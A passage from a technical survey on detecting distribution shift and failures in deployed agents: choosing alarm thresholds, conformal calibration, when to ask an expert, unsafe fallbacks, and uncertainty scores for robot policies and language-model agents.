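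*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) looks for ambiguity in task demonstrations before deployment. For each feature on a list, such as the distance to a laptop, the robot compares how much the feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulated runs where the robot either pursues or ignores it. If the demonstrations leave the feature's importance unclear, the robot tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and collects more demonstrations about it. In CoinRun, this could reveal that the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, provided that both the coin and the right-hand end were on the list.

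## Setting the alarm and choosing what follows it

A robot that asks about an ambiguous goal before deployment can wait for the answer, but once an agent is in use, its monitor must decide at every step whether to let it act or call the fallback. That decision depends on a threshold, which engineers usually have to choose from clean runs alone.

### Three ways to choose a threshold

Sedlmeier and colleagues set the threshold at the average uncertainty on the training data plus one standard deviation, which they called a "viable first solution". If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of familiar states exceed this threshold. (Selby and Staley's decision metric also assumes a normal distribution.) But uncertainty can't be negative, and its distribution may have a long upper tail. If the distribution is exponential, for example, 13.5% of familiar states exceed the threshold. The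 false-alarm rate therefore depends on the shape of the distribution and not on how many false alarms the application can tolerate.

Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores on familiar data lets the engineer choose the false-alarm rate directly. *Beyond Penalization* (2026), which detects unfamiliar actions in offline reinforcement learning, sets its threshold at the 99th percentile of the errors on familiar data, so about 1% of familiar actions exceed it. Estimating a very high percentile takes a lot of data, because only ten of 1,000 familiar scores lie above the 99th percentile.

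The strictest rule sets the threshold at the highest score from the clean runs. If a monitor has recorded 9,999 clean scores and the next clean score is equally likely to take any rank among the 10,000, the chance that it exceeds all the others is 1 in 10,000. But one unusually high clean score can set the threshold too high, as happened with PEDM, whose alarms came late on the lunar lander.

| Threshold | Familiar steps flagged | False alarms in 500 steps | Chance of at least one, if steps are independent |
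|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus one standard deviation (normal scores) | 16% | 79 | almost 100% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 25 | almost 100% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 5 | 99% |
| Highest of 9,999 clean scores | 0.01% | 0.05 | 5% |

A formula can also promise more than it delivers. For their ensembles of critics in domain randomization, Danesh and colleagues propose a threshold meant to cap the false-alarm rate at a chosen level:

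τ = σ² + zσ/√N

Here σ² is the variance on familiar data, N is the number of critics, and z is 1.64 for a cap of 5%. The formula adds a variance to a standard deviation, so its false-alarm rate depends on the units of the reward. With σ = 0.2 and five critics, τ is 0.19, or 4.7 times the familiar variance. If the engineers multiply every reward by 10, σ becomes 2 and τ becomes 5.5, only 1.4 times the familiar variance. The alarm then goes off far more easily, even though the critics disagree as much as before relative to their predictions. Anyone using the formula would have to check the actual false-alarm rate on clean runs.

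### From one step to a whole episode

A low false-alarm rate per step can still produce false alarms in most episodes, because every step is another chance for one. At a rate of 5% per step, if the steps are independent, the chance of completing a clean 500-step episode without a false alarm is 0.95⁵⁰⁰, or about 7 in a trillion. Under the same assumption, limiting false alarms to one clean episode in 20 would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step.

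Successive steps usually resemble each other, so false alarms cluster. If the score changes only every 20 steps, a 500-step episode has 25 independent chances for a false alarm. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or 72%. If the score never changed within an episode, the chance would be 5%, but an episode with a false alarm would have one at all 500 steps. The average is 25 flagged steps per episode regardless of clustering. Clustering matters a great deal if the first alarm ends the episode, since later alarms would then do no further harm.

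For DEXTER+C, Nasvytis and colleagues record the highest running total in each clean episode and set the threshold at a percentile of those maxima, so they don't need to know how the steps depend on each other. At the 95th percentile, about one clean episode in 20 should raise an alarm. The method needs many clean episodes because each one contributes a single number.

Smoothing the scores can reveal a small, lasting change with few false alarms. Suppose normal scores are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a fault raises the mean to 1. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per step requires a threshold of 3.72, which a single faulty step exceeds only 0.3% of the time. Averaging 20 scores shrinks the standard deviation to 0.22, so the threshold can drop to 0.83. Once the window contains only faulty steps, the average exceeds that threshold 77% of the time.

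Smoothing helps by averaging out independent noise in the scores. If the scores stay high for 20 steps at a time during normal driving, the average stays high too. Smoothing also doesn't lower the false-alarm rate by itself. An engineer who sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of smoothed scores from normal driving still flags 5% of those steps, but the flagged steps come in longer runs.

### When the shift is rare

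Suppose one step in 1,000 is shifted, and a monitor catches 95% of shifted steps while flagging 37.8% of normal ones, PEDM's rate in the July benchmark. Over 100,000 steps, the monitor correctly flags 95 of the 100 shifted steps and wrongly flags about 37,760 of the 99,900 normal ones, so about one alarm in 400 is correct.

ACTI had the lowest false-positive rate in the November benchmark, 12.8%, but would still give about 135 false alarms for each true one. For half of the alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one normal step in 1,000. AUROC does not show this problem because it does not depend on how rare the shift is.

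Counting steps makes the monitor look worse than it is in one respect. If the 100 shifted steps all belong to a single fault, one early alarm among them is enough to trigger the fallback. But the other 99,900 steps would fill almost 200 normal episodes of 500 steps, and at this rate nearly every episode would contain a false alarm.

### When asking is worth the cost

Whether 400 alarms per true one are too many depends on what the agent could lose. Let p be the probability that the agent's next action leads to harm, H the cost of that harm, and c the cost of asking for help. Acting alone has an expected cost of pH. If the helper always prevents the harm, asking costs c. The agent should therefore ask if

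pH > c

or, equivalently, if p is greater than c/H.

If we assume for now that every shifted step leads to harm, p for the monitor in the base-rate example is 95/37,857, or 0.25%, after an alarm and about 0.008% without one. If a crash is 1,000 times as bad as asking a question, pH after an alarm is 2.5 times c, so the agent should ask, even though the alarm is almost certainly false. Without an alarm, pH is 0.08 times c, so the agent should carry on. If a crash is only 100 times as bad as asking a question, the agent should ignore the alarm.

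If only one in ten shifted steps leads to harm, rather than every one as assumed, p after an alarm falls to 0.025%. Asking is then not worthwhile even when a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a question.

The ensemble's spread can't replace p in the formula because it is not a probability. The five value networks on the icy road had a variance of 12.4, and a probability can't be greater than 1. Dividing by the largest variance on record would bring it into the right range, but a result of 0.3 would not mean that 30% of such steps end in harm. The variance also depends on the units of reward, so multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies it by 100 without making a crash any more likely. Mittag and colleagues note in their July benchmark that disagreement is not a calibrated probability by itself, and they list this as its main limitation.

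A calibrated probability matches how often the event occurs. To turn the spread into one, an engineer could collect many past steps with a variance between 10 and 15 and count how many led to harm. If 20 out of 1,000 did, p for that range is 2%. This requires records of harm, and the 2% holds in new conditions only if steps with that variance are just as likely to lead to harm there. They may not be, since the uncertainty of Lütjens and colleagues' robot under different sensor faults was a poor guide to how much being cautious helped.

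### Conformal calibration

In its simplest form, conformal calibration turns a set of clean scores into a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. It requires no records of harm and no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

1. Train the agent and the detector, then freeze them.
2. Compute the detector's score on n clean examples that it did not train on.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate α and sort the n scores from lowest to highest.
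4. Set the threshold at the score in position k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. Raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the threshold.

With 99 clean scores and α = 5%, k is 95. If the new example is also clean, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the combined scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks from 96 to 100, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. (Ties can only lower it.)

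The argument requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. Scores from successive steps of one episode generally aren't exchangeable, because they drift and neighbouring steps are alike. Calibrating on one score per episode, such as the maximum, is safer. The guarantee also holds only on average over all clean examples, so a monitor could raise a false alarm half the time at one awkward junction and still have an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

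Domain shift breaks exchangeability between the clean scores and the new ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover shifted examples. It still holds for the false-alarm rate, which concerns only clean examples, but clean data can't guarantee a detection rate. If a shift leaves the scores unchanged, the monitor detects it 5% of the time, and less often if the shift lowers the scores.

Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed detection rate for their detector of unfamiliar transitions. It uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that, given the previous state, compress the next state into a short code and then reconstruct it. Reconstruction tends to be poor for transitions that were rare in training. They run the agent in the training environment, pool the reconstruction errors of all five networks, and set the threshold so that a fraction δ of these errors fall below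 it. The alarm goes off if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold. According to the paper, this guarantees a detection rate of 1 − δ.

With δ = 0.05, the threshold is near the bottom of the list. A single network would have an error above it on about 95% of normal transitions, so the promised 95% is its false-alarm rate. The detection rate would also be at least 95% if shifted transitions tend to produce errors at least as large as normal ones, but a monitor that raised alarms at random on 95% of steps would also detect about 95% of shifted transitions.

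Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate leads to a high false-positive rate, and they use five networks to reduce false positives. If the networks' errors were independent, all five would exceed the threshold on 0.95⁵, or 77%, of normal transitions. But requiring all five to exceed it can also reduce detection of shifted transitions, so 95% detection is no longer guaranteed, even if errors are larger under shift.

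Across four control tasks, the detector's overall AUROC was 0.759 to 0.875, and it beat the best of four other detectors on every task, by 0.012 to 0.076. Each test used 1,000 unaltered episodes, plus 500 with disturbed actions and 500 with altered physics. These results support reconstruction error as a score, but they don't test the guarantee, which concerns a single threshold.

### Learning to ask an expert the agent has never met

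An engineer can choose the threshold that gives the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for expert help, instead of fixing a false-alarm rate. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) poses this problem for a "novice" agent that trains alone and has access to an expert only after deployment. At each step, a coordination rule decides whether the novice or the expert acts, so the novice can regain control after the expert takes over.

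An earlier version of the paper, in which Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods, covers 19 environments. Three are MiniGrid mazes that are larger or more complex in testing. For example, a 5-by-5 maze with a locked door becomes 8-by-8. Eleven are Procgen games, with easy levels in training and hard levels in testing. The other five are CLIPort tasks, in which a robot arm follows instructions to move objects, and the objects in testing have new shapes and colours. The experts are policies trained on the test tasks or, for the robot arm, hand-written programs.

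Each step the expert takes lowers the score by a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step. If the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, its average is 0.1. With α = 0.5, help on 20 steps subtracts 20 × 0.05 = 1 point. At α = 1, leaving every step to the expert gives a score of about zero. Danesh and colleagues scored each method over six values of α because users will value an expert's time differently.

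The simplest methods always used the expert, never used the expert, or decided whether to use the expert by a coin toss. Another asked the expert at random with a tuned probability. Five set a threshold on a measure of the novice's action scores or probabilities, such as entropy, and seven applied the anomaly detector Deep-SVDD to different inputs. The remaining seven were reference policies trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with the expert present, like the two comparison policies in CoinRun.

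To choose a threshold without the expert or the test tasks, Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation on the training tasks. They trained a weaker copy of the novice, for instance with 10 demonstrations instead of 100. The weak copy stood in for the novice, and the real novice, which had mastered these tasks, stood in for the expert. For the methods based on action scores, they tried thresholds at every tenth percentile of the weak copy's scores and kept the one that produced the highest reward.

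The rehearsal still relies on some test data, because the designer has to know roughly how well the real novice will do on the test tasks to make the copy suitably weak. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable copy. A more serious concern is that the copy and the real novice may fail differently. The copy fails because it has had too little training, and it may show high uncertainty when it does, whereas a fully trained novice can fail under shift with low uncertainty, like the agent that runs past the coin. A threshold tuned on the copy might then be far too high or too low for the novice.

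Still, the threshold was not the main problem. When Danesh and colleagues chose it using the real expert and test tasks, results barely improved in most environments, with CoinRun among the exceptions. Replacing the whole method with a reference policy improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. In a task where a robot arm packs pairs of objects into boxes, the worst reference policy scored 0.83 and the best practical method 0.73. On the other four robot-arm tasks, the reference policies led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

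No practical method performed well consistently. The most successful one came first in only 3 of the 19 environments. Tuned random asking beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, as random asking had beaten the action-based alarms in CoinRun. Thresholds on action scores did significantly better than Deep-SVDD in 10 environments. Practical methods came close to the reference policies in three environments: the locked-door maze, a maze with lava, and a climbing game.

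A threshold can only select the steps where one number is high or low. If that number is only weakly related to whether the expert would help, moving the threshold changes how often the agent asks but hardly improves its timing. The reference policies could learn more complex rules and had experience with the test tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their lead an engineer could recover without that experience.

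### When the fallback is unsafe

The cost rule assumed that help always prevents the harm. In practice, every fallback has conditions under which it makes matters worse.

Stopping is safe for a robot arm in an empty cage or a car at the side of the road. But a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, a drone can't stop its motors mid-air, and a walking robot that freezes mid-stride may fall. The shift that set off the alarm can also make stopping harder. An emergency stop that takes 20 metres on a dry road may take 100 on ice.

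A simpler controller can keep the machine moving, perhaps more slowly. In their review of safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues describe a system that calculates which states a learned controller could reach over a short time and switches to a safety controller if any of them is unsafe. The calculation needs a correct model of the machine. If the lunar lander's left engine command fires the right engine, a simple controller that doesn't account for the fault will also steer the wrong way. The simpler controller also has to take over while recovery is still possible, since no controller can land a craft that is already falling too fast for its engines to slow it in time.

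A human may understand a situation that neither controller can handle, but needs time to look and react. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle 100 metres away. The monitor raises an alarm after one second, with 80 metres left. If the driver takes three seconds to respond, only 20 metres remain, but the car needs 40 metres to stop when braking at 5 metres per second squared. If the car had started braking at the alarm, it would have stopped with 40 metres to spare. It is therefore better here to brake first and then ask the driver, provided that the road behind is clear.

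The best response also depends on what has changed. Hodge and colleagues point out that a car may need to handle a blurred road sign differently from an unfamiliar one. Slowing down may give the camera a clearer view of the blurred sign, but it won't help the car interpret the unfamiliar one. A single uncertainty score doesn't distinguish between the two cases, so the system needs other information to choose a fallback.

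Handing control back needs its own rule. If the agent resumes as soon as its score falls below the threshold, control will switch back and forth every few steps when the score hovers there. A lower threshold for resuming, or a minimum time under the fallback, would prevent this. The helper's actions can also lead to situations the agent never reached by itself, which Danesh and colleagues count as a source of shift. The score may then stay high because of the help, even after the original danger has passed.

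False alarms can wear down the human fallback too. With about 400 alarms for each true one, an operator who dismisses every alarm is right 99.7% of the time and gets very little feedback that this is a mistake. If the operator acts on only a fraction h of the alarms, the rule for asking becomes

hpH > c

In the example where a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a question, pH was 2.5 times c. If each alarm still causes a loss of c by interrupting the operator, asking stops being worthwhile once the operator ignores more than about 60% of the alarms. A threshold that was right for an attentive operator can therefore become wrong if its false alarms lead the operator to ignore too many alarms, even though the agent, the monitor and the road haven't changed.

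## Pretrained robot policies and language-model agents

An engineer who trains a small agent from scratch knows what data it learned from and can train several copies for an ensemble. Both are difficult when the agent is built on a large pretrained model.

Suppose a robot policy starts from a pretrained language model and learns kitchen tasks from demonstrations with English instructions. An instruction in German is unlike any in the demonstrations, but the language model may have trained on a lot of German text. If its developer hasn't published the training data, nobody else can check whether it did. "Out-of-distribution" then has a clear meaning only in relation to the demonstrations. Training a second copy from scratch could also cost as much as training the first.

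Most studies of these agents therefore test whether a score is higher in failed runs, the target Guérin and colleagues recommended. A good result on such a test doesn't show that the score detects domain shift.

### Comparing two copies of a robot policy

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images, a written instruction and readings of the robot's position, and outputs the next actions. SmolVLA, a small VLA with 550 million parameters, outputs 50 actions at a time. Like many recent VLAs, it uses flow matching, which starts from random numbers and changes them in small steps until they form a sequence of actions. At each step, a network computes a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the change.

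Different random numbers can lead to different actions. If the demonstrators sometimes reached round a cup from the left and sometimes from the right, a good policy may do either, so the spread of its sampled actions is mostly aleatoric. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) proposed velocity-field disagreement (VFD) to estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty. They fine-tuned one pretrained model twice on the same data, shuffled differently each time, and compared the two copies.

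1. Draw random numbers and let the first copy turn them into actions in ten steps.
2. At every step, compute the velocity that each copy gives at that point.
3. Square the distance between the two velocities and multiply it by s/(1 − s), where s rises from 0 at the random numbers to 1 at the finished actions.
4. Average over the steps, then swap the copies and repeat.

The weight s/(1 − s) is 0.11 at s = 0.1, near the start, and 9 at s = 0.9, near the finished actions, so a disagreement at the later point counts 81 times as much. Römer and colleagues derived this weight from a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If both copies have learned to go left and right equally often, their velocities match and the score is close to zero, even though the sampled actions vary.

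They tested VFD as a failure alarm on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the object layouts, camera angles and other features of LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks. They also tested it on a real arm with unfamiliar objects in the background, such as fruit or a pan. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failed runs that trigger an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't. Guessing gives 0.5. VFD scored 0.79 on LIBERO-Plus and 0.73 on the real arm.

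Across these tests and a simpler simulated task, VFD averaged 0.72, 8 percentage points above the best of four other methods. It raised no alarm in 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors of unfamiliar observations. Those detectors more often stopped a robot that was successfully handling something new.

The second copy made each decision on the real arm take 1.53 times as long. A faster version, which adds random noise to the weights of a single policy, took 1.17 times as long and had a balanced accuracy of 0.68.

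### Perturbing a single copy

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, developed the idea of perturbing the weights further. They reasoned that where training has settled what the policy should do, slightly different weights should still produce much the same actions. They replace selected weight matrices W in the policy with

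W + (σ/√d) ABᵀ

Here A and B contain random numbers, d is the number of inputs to the matrix, and σ sets the strength of the change. A and B have 64 columns each, so they take far less memory than a second full matrix. The monitor runs the original policy and four altered versions from the same starting noise and computes the variance of their actions. The robot carries out only the original policy's actions.

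Lee and Har tested this on π0.5, a larger VLA, in 6,000 simulated runs covering 12 combinations of task set and shift. The shifts changed the objects' positions, the surroundings, or the objects' colour, texture or size. They also fine-tuned π0.5 to use a real robot arm to put a green cup in a box, then tested it with a black cup.

| Score | Mean AUROC for failure, 12 simulated tests | AUROC for failure, black cup |
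|---|---|---|
| Distance from clusters of familiar features | 0.625 | 0.822 |
| Random network distillation | 0.736 | 0.948 |
| Variance of sampled actions | 0.814 | 0.803 |
| Entropy of sampled positions | 0.843 | 0.716 |
| Variance under perturbed weights | 0.866 | 0.862 |

Perturbing the weights beat the variance of sampled actions in all 12 simulated tests, which supports measuring epistemic uncertainty. But it beat the entropy of sampled positions in only six. Most of its lead over entropy in average score comes from one test with moved objects, where entropy scored 0.428. Without that test, weight perturbation averages 0.886 and entropy averages 0.880.

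In one simulated run, the plate had moved, and the robot put the bowl where the plate used to be. The uncertainty score crossed its threshold before the mistake, unlike in the similar case of the agent that ran past the coin, where uncertainty did not rise. In some tests, novelty was a poor predictor of failure. With altered objects in one task set, π0.5 still succeeded in 97.8% of runs, so a perfect detector of the alteration would have raised a false alarm about failure in nearly all of them.

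Lee and Har needed examples of failure to choose σ, although they call the method training-free. In simulation the best value was 0.6. On the real arm they chose 0.1 using 20 successes and 10 failures with the green cup, and at 0.3 the AUROC had already fallen to 0.40, worse than guessing. Reusing the simulation's value on the real arm might therefore have made the alarm useless.

### Adding an uncertainty estimate after training

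*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate a trained policy's uncertainty without changing its weights. The method runs the policy on the demonstrations it was trained on, stores its internal features, and uses a Gaussian process to score how far a new observation's features are from the stored ones. The deep kernel learning that Charpentier and colleagues tested also applies a Gaussian process to an encoder's features, but here the encoder is the existing policy, so the method can be added to a robot already in use. The score measures distance from the demonstrations only, so an observation can count as unfamiliar even if it resembles other data the model was pretrained on.

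In tests on SmolVLA, this kernel score did about as well as VFD at predicting which of ten LIBERO tasks would be hard for the robot. The rank correlation with success was 0.77 for one version of the kernel score and 0.75 for VFD, but counting the demonstrations for each task did better, at 0.82. At the start, seven of the ten tasks had no demonstrations and the robot almost always failed at them, so a score could do well just by separating trained tasks from untrained ones.

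Predicting failures within a task was much harder. The best kernel score had an AUROC of 0.61 and VFD had 0.55. No score could have done very well, because the robot often succeeded in some runs and failed in others from the same starting position. After some further training, differences between such runs accounted for 44% of the variation in outcomes.

Keller and colleagues also ran one of the few direct tests of shift detection in a VLA. They trained SmolVLA on all ten tasks, changed the starting observations in 17 ways, and measured how well each score separated changed observations from normal ones. The table gives results for six of the changes, and its kernel score uses features close to the action output.

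| Change | Kernel score (AUROC) | VFD (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| One typing error in the instruction | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Instruction translated into German | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Random noise on the camera images | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Target object moved by 10 cm | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Robot's reported position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Instruction for a different task, with its objects absent | 1.00 | 0.97 |

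Over all 17 changes, the averages were 0.86 and 0.80. Both scores largely missed the false position reading, but a separate kernel score that used only the robot's position data detected it perfectly. Both scores did detect an instruction for a different task, while scores that used only the instruction or only the images stayed at chance, because the instruction and the images were each familiar and only their combination was new.

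Changes that were easier to detect tended to do more harm, with rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Among changes that the kernel score detected almost perfectly, the loss of success ranged from under 20 percentage points to complete failure. Some scene changes lowered success by about 40 points but were only moderately detectable.

### Detectors that learn from failures

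A small network can learn from recordings of failed runs to recognize failure in the policy's internal features, but a recording usually has only one label for the whole run. An earlier detector, SAFE, applies that label to every step, so when a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then drops it, the correct grasp is also labeled a failure.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, train a detector to find the bad steps itself. Suppose it scores five steps of a failed run 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and the highest score in a successful run is 0.3. Training pushes the failed run's highest score, 0.9, above the successful run's 0.3 by a set margin. It also finds the sharpest rise in the failed run, from 0.2 to 0.8, and pushes the average score after the rise above the average before it.

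The table shows the best balanced accuracy from each group of methods on tasks held out of the detector's training.

| Policy and benchmark | Novelty detectors | Repeated sampling | SAFE | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.639 | 0.671 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.681 | 0.732 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.704 | 0.591 | 0.641 | 0.713 |

The learned detectors had a clear advantage on LIBERO-10. On VLABench, another simulated benchmark, Hide-and-Seek barely beat a novelty detector that measures distance to the nearest stored examples, and the gap was smaller than the variation between random seeds. On a real arm controlled by π0.5, Hide-and-Seek scored 0.914 and 0.972 on held-out tasks from two task sets. It took only a millisecond per step.

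A task can be new to the detector without involving unfamiliar conditions. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tests SAFE under harder shifts, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and new starting positions on a real arm. The paper's own method also trains the detector and sets its threshold using runs with extra objects or reworded instructions. The paper reports F1 averaged over nine threshold settings.

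| Method | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

SAFE did worse on the real arm than an alarm that goes off in every run. SAFECAST improved on SAFE in all four tests, but it also did worse than the constant alarm with π0 on the real arm. The averages include some poor thresholds, so a well-chosen one might do better. Even so, a detector trained on failures can't be relied on in conditions unlike its training runs. SAFECAST reduces the problem by anticipating some of those conditions, but Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that it may still fail under other shifts.

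VFD and perturbed weights worked reasonably well under several shifts without learning from failures from those shifts. It isn't clear whether they would beat a learned detector under the same conditions, because Park and colleagues didn't compare against either method, and neither Römer and colleagues nor Lee and Har included a detector trained on failures.

### Confidence in one answer and success over many steps

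A language-model agent works on a task by writing text, which can include commands to tools such as a search engine or a database, and then reading the results. Most methods for scoring its uncertainty come from research on question answering.

Sequence probability is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the sequence probability is 0.36. The score falls as an answer gets longer, and it can be low for a correct answer that is worded unusually. To get stated confidence, the user asks the model how likely its answer is to be right. A third method samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer.

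Comparing meanings works less well for actions, because two commands that differ by one character may delete different files. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that whether two actions are equivalent also depends on their consequences for the task.

They also prove that perfectly calibrated confidence at each step isn't enough to give the right confidence for a whole run. Suppose a task requires two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the agent correctly reports 50% confidence in each. Multiplying these gives 25% for the task, but the true chance is 50% if the steps always succeed or fail together, and zero if exactly one of them succeeds each time.

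For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With p₁ = p₂ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both steps succeed is 0.855, while multiplying p₁ by p₂ gives 0.81. The calculation also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent may be able to repeat a failed search. An agent's confidence in its own words also cannot show that a database has returned an outdated record.

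Lin and colleagues measured these effects in four models, over runs of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, both models tested were more likely to succeed at a step if they had succeeded at earlier ones. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates for each step therefore underestimated the chance of a run without errors. In chains of questions, they found this correlation in only one of four conditions, where it was weak.

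They also found that averaging over all steps can hide overconfidence late in a run. Suppose an agent reports 70% confidence at step 5 in 100 runs and at step 40 in another 100. If 80 of the first group and 60 of the second succeed, the pooled success rate is 70% and the agent looks perfectly calibrated. But at step 40, when it may be about to do something irreversible, it is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

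### Passing uncertainty from step to step

In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) first tested how well two ordinary scores, sequence probability and stated confidence, predict failure. They used the model Qwen3.5-27B on τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer requests. On airline tasks, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.205, far worse than guessing (0.5), and stated confidence had 0.485. On retail tasks, the figures were 0.301 and 0.523. But in their main comparison, sequence probability scored 0.547 for the same model on the same benchmark, so the result may depend heavily on how the probabilities are combined over a run.

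Their own method, RUPA, lets a step inherit uncertainty from earlier steps that it depends on. It links steps when, for example, one repeats another or responds to an error message. A repetition has a strength of 0.95, while merely being the next step has a strength of 0.35. Suppose the model is confident about its current step, which repeats a step with an uncertainty of 0.8 and directly follows one with an uncertainty of 0.2. Leaving out smaller adjustments, the inherited uncertainty is

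(0.95 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.2) / (0.95 + 0.35) ≈ 0.64

The step gets a high score because the agent is repeating something that was doubtful the first time. RUPA measures uncertainty from error messages and empty tool results as well as from the model's confidence in its own text.

Ma and colleagues tested six open models on τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks), and GAIA (questions that require research and tools). The table gives the mean AUROC for predicting failure.

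| Model | Entropy | Sequence probability | Best earlier method for agents | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.861 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.694 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the highest average for every model, but the choice of model mattered more than the choice of method. Plain entropy with Gemma 4 31B predicted failure better than RUPA did with any other model. With GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA's AUROC was exactly 0.5. Because results varied so much between models, these figures may not apply to the stronger proprietary models now in use.

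The links between steps did contribute something. With MiniMax-M2.7, replacing them with random links lowered the average AUROC from 0.718 to 0.681.

These tests don't involve a real change of domain. Ma and colleagues didn't compare tasks that resemble a model's training data with tasks that don't, which would be hard to do with pretrained language models. Lin and colleagues' main findings are about how confidence goes wrong during a run, not after a switch to a different kind of task.

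### Acting on doubt

A language-model agent can use its uncertainty to choose its next action instead of stopping. Ma and colleagues had four of the models sample several possible actions at each step and take the one with the lowest RUPA score. Average success on Terminal-Bench 2 was 22%, compared with 13% when the agent chose among the samples at random and 16% when it used entropy. On GAIA, average success was 28% with RUPA, 21% with random choice and 23% with entropy.

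GPT-OSS-120B's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 7.9% to 20.2%, although RUPA did not distinguish its failed runs from its successful ones. The success rate could still improve because choosing an action, like exploration, depends only on how the score ranks the available options.

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026) combines the two uses in a robot. The system samples several action sequences and carries out the one it predicts is closest to what an expert would do. It can also pause the robot when the policy's internal features are too far from those in normal runs.

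Robots can also ask for demonstrations where they are most uncertain. Römer and colleagues used VFD to decide which starting scenes a human should demonstrate for three tasks on a real arm. After 150 demonstrations, success averaged 47%, 8 to 25 percentage points higher than with three other selection methods. In simulation, Keller and colleagues found that 75 requests guided by a kernel score raised SmolVLA's success to 65.7%, compared with 54.7% for random requests. But the random requests often repeated demonstrations the robot already had and produced only 46 new ones on average, so some of the gain may come from avoiding repeats.

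Keller and colleagues also tested handing the whole task to a stronger policy, which stood in for a human helper. They measured the share of starting situations the weaker policy could handle itself while overall success stayed within two percentage points of always using the helper. That share was 30% with the better kernel score and 21% with VFD. Handing over at random would give only about 5%, based on the policies' average success rates.

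The shares were much higher when the situations included deliberate changes such as a blacked-out camera or a reworded instruction. The robot could then keep 76% with the kernel score and 73% with VFD. However, the helper had trained on the same kinds of change. With the robot's wrist camera blacked out, the helper succeeded in half its runs, while the weaker robot never did. When something hid most of the target object, the helper did 9 percentage points worse than the weaker robot.
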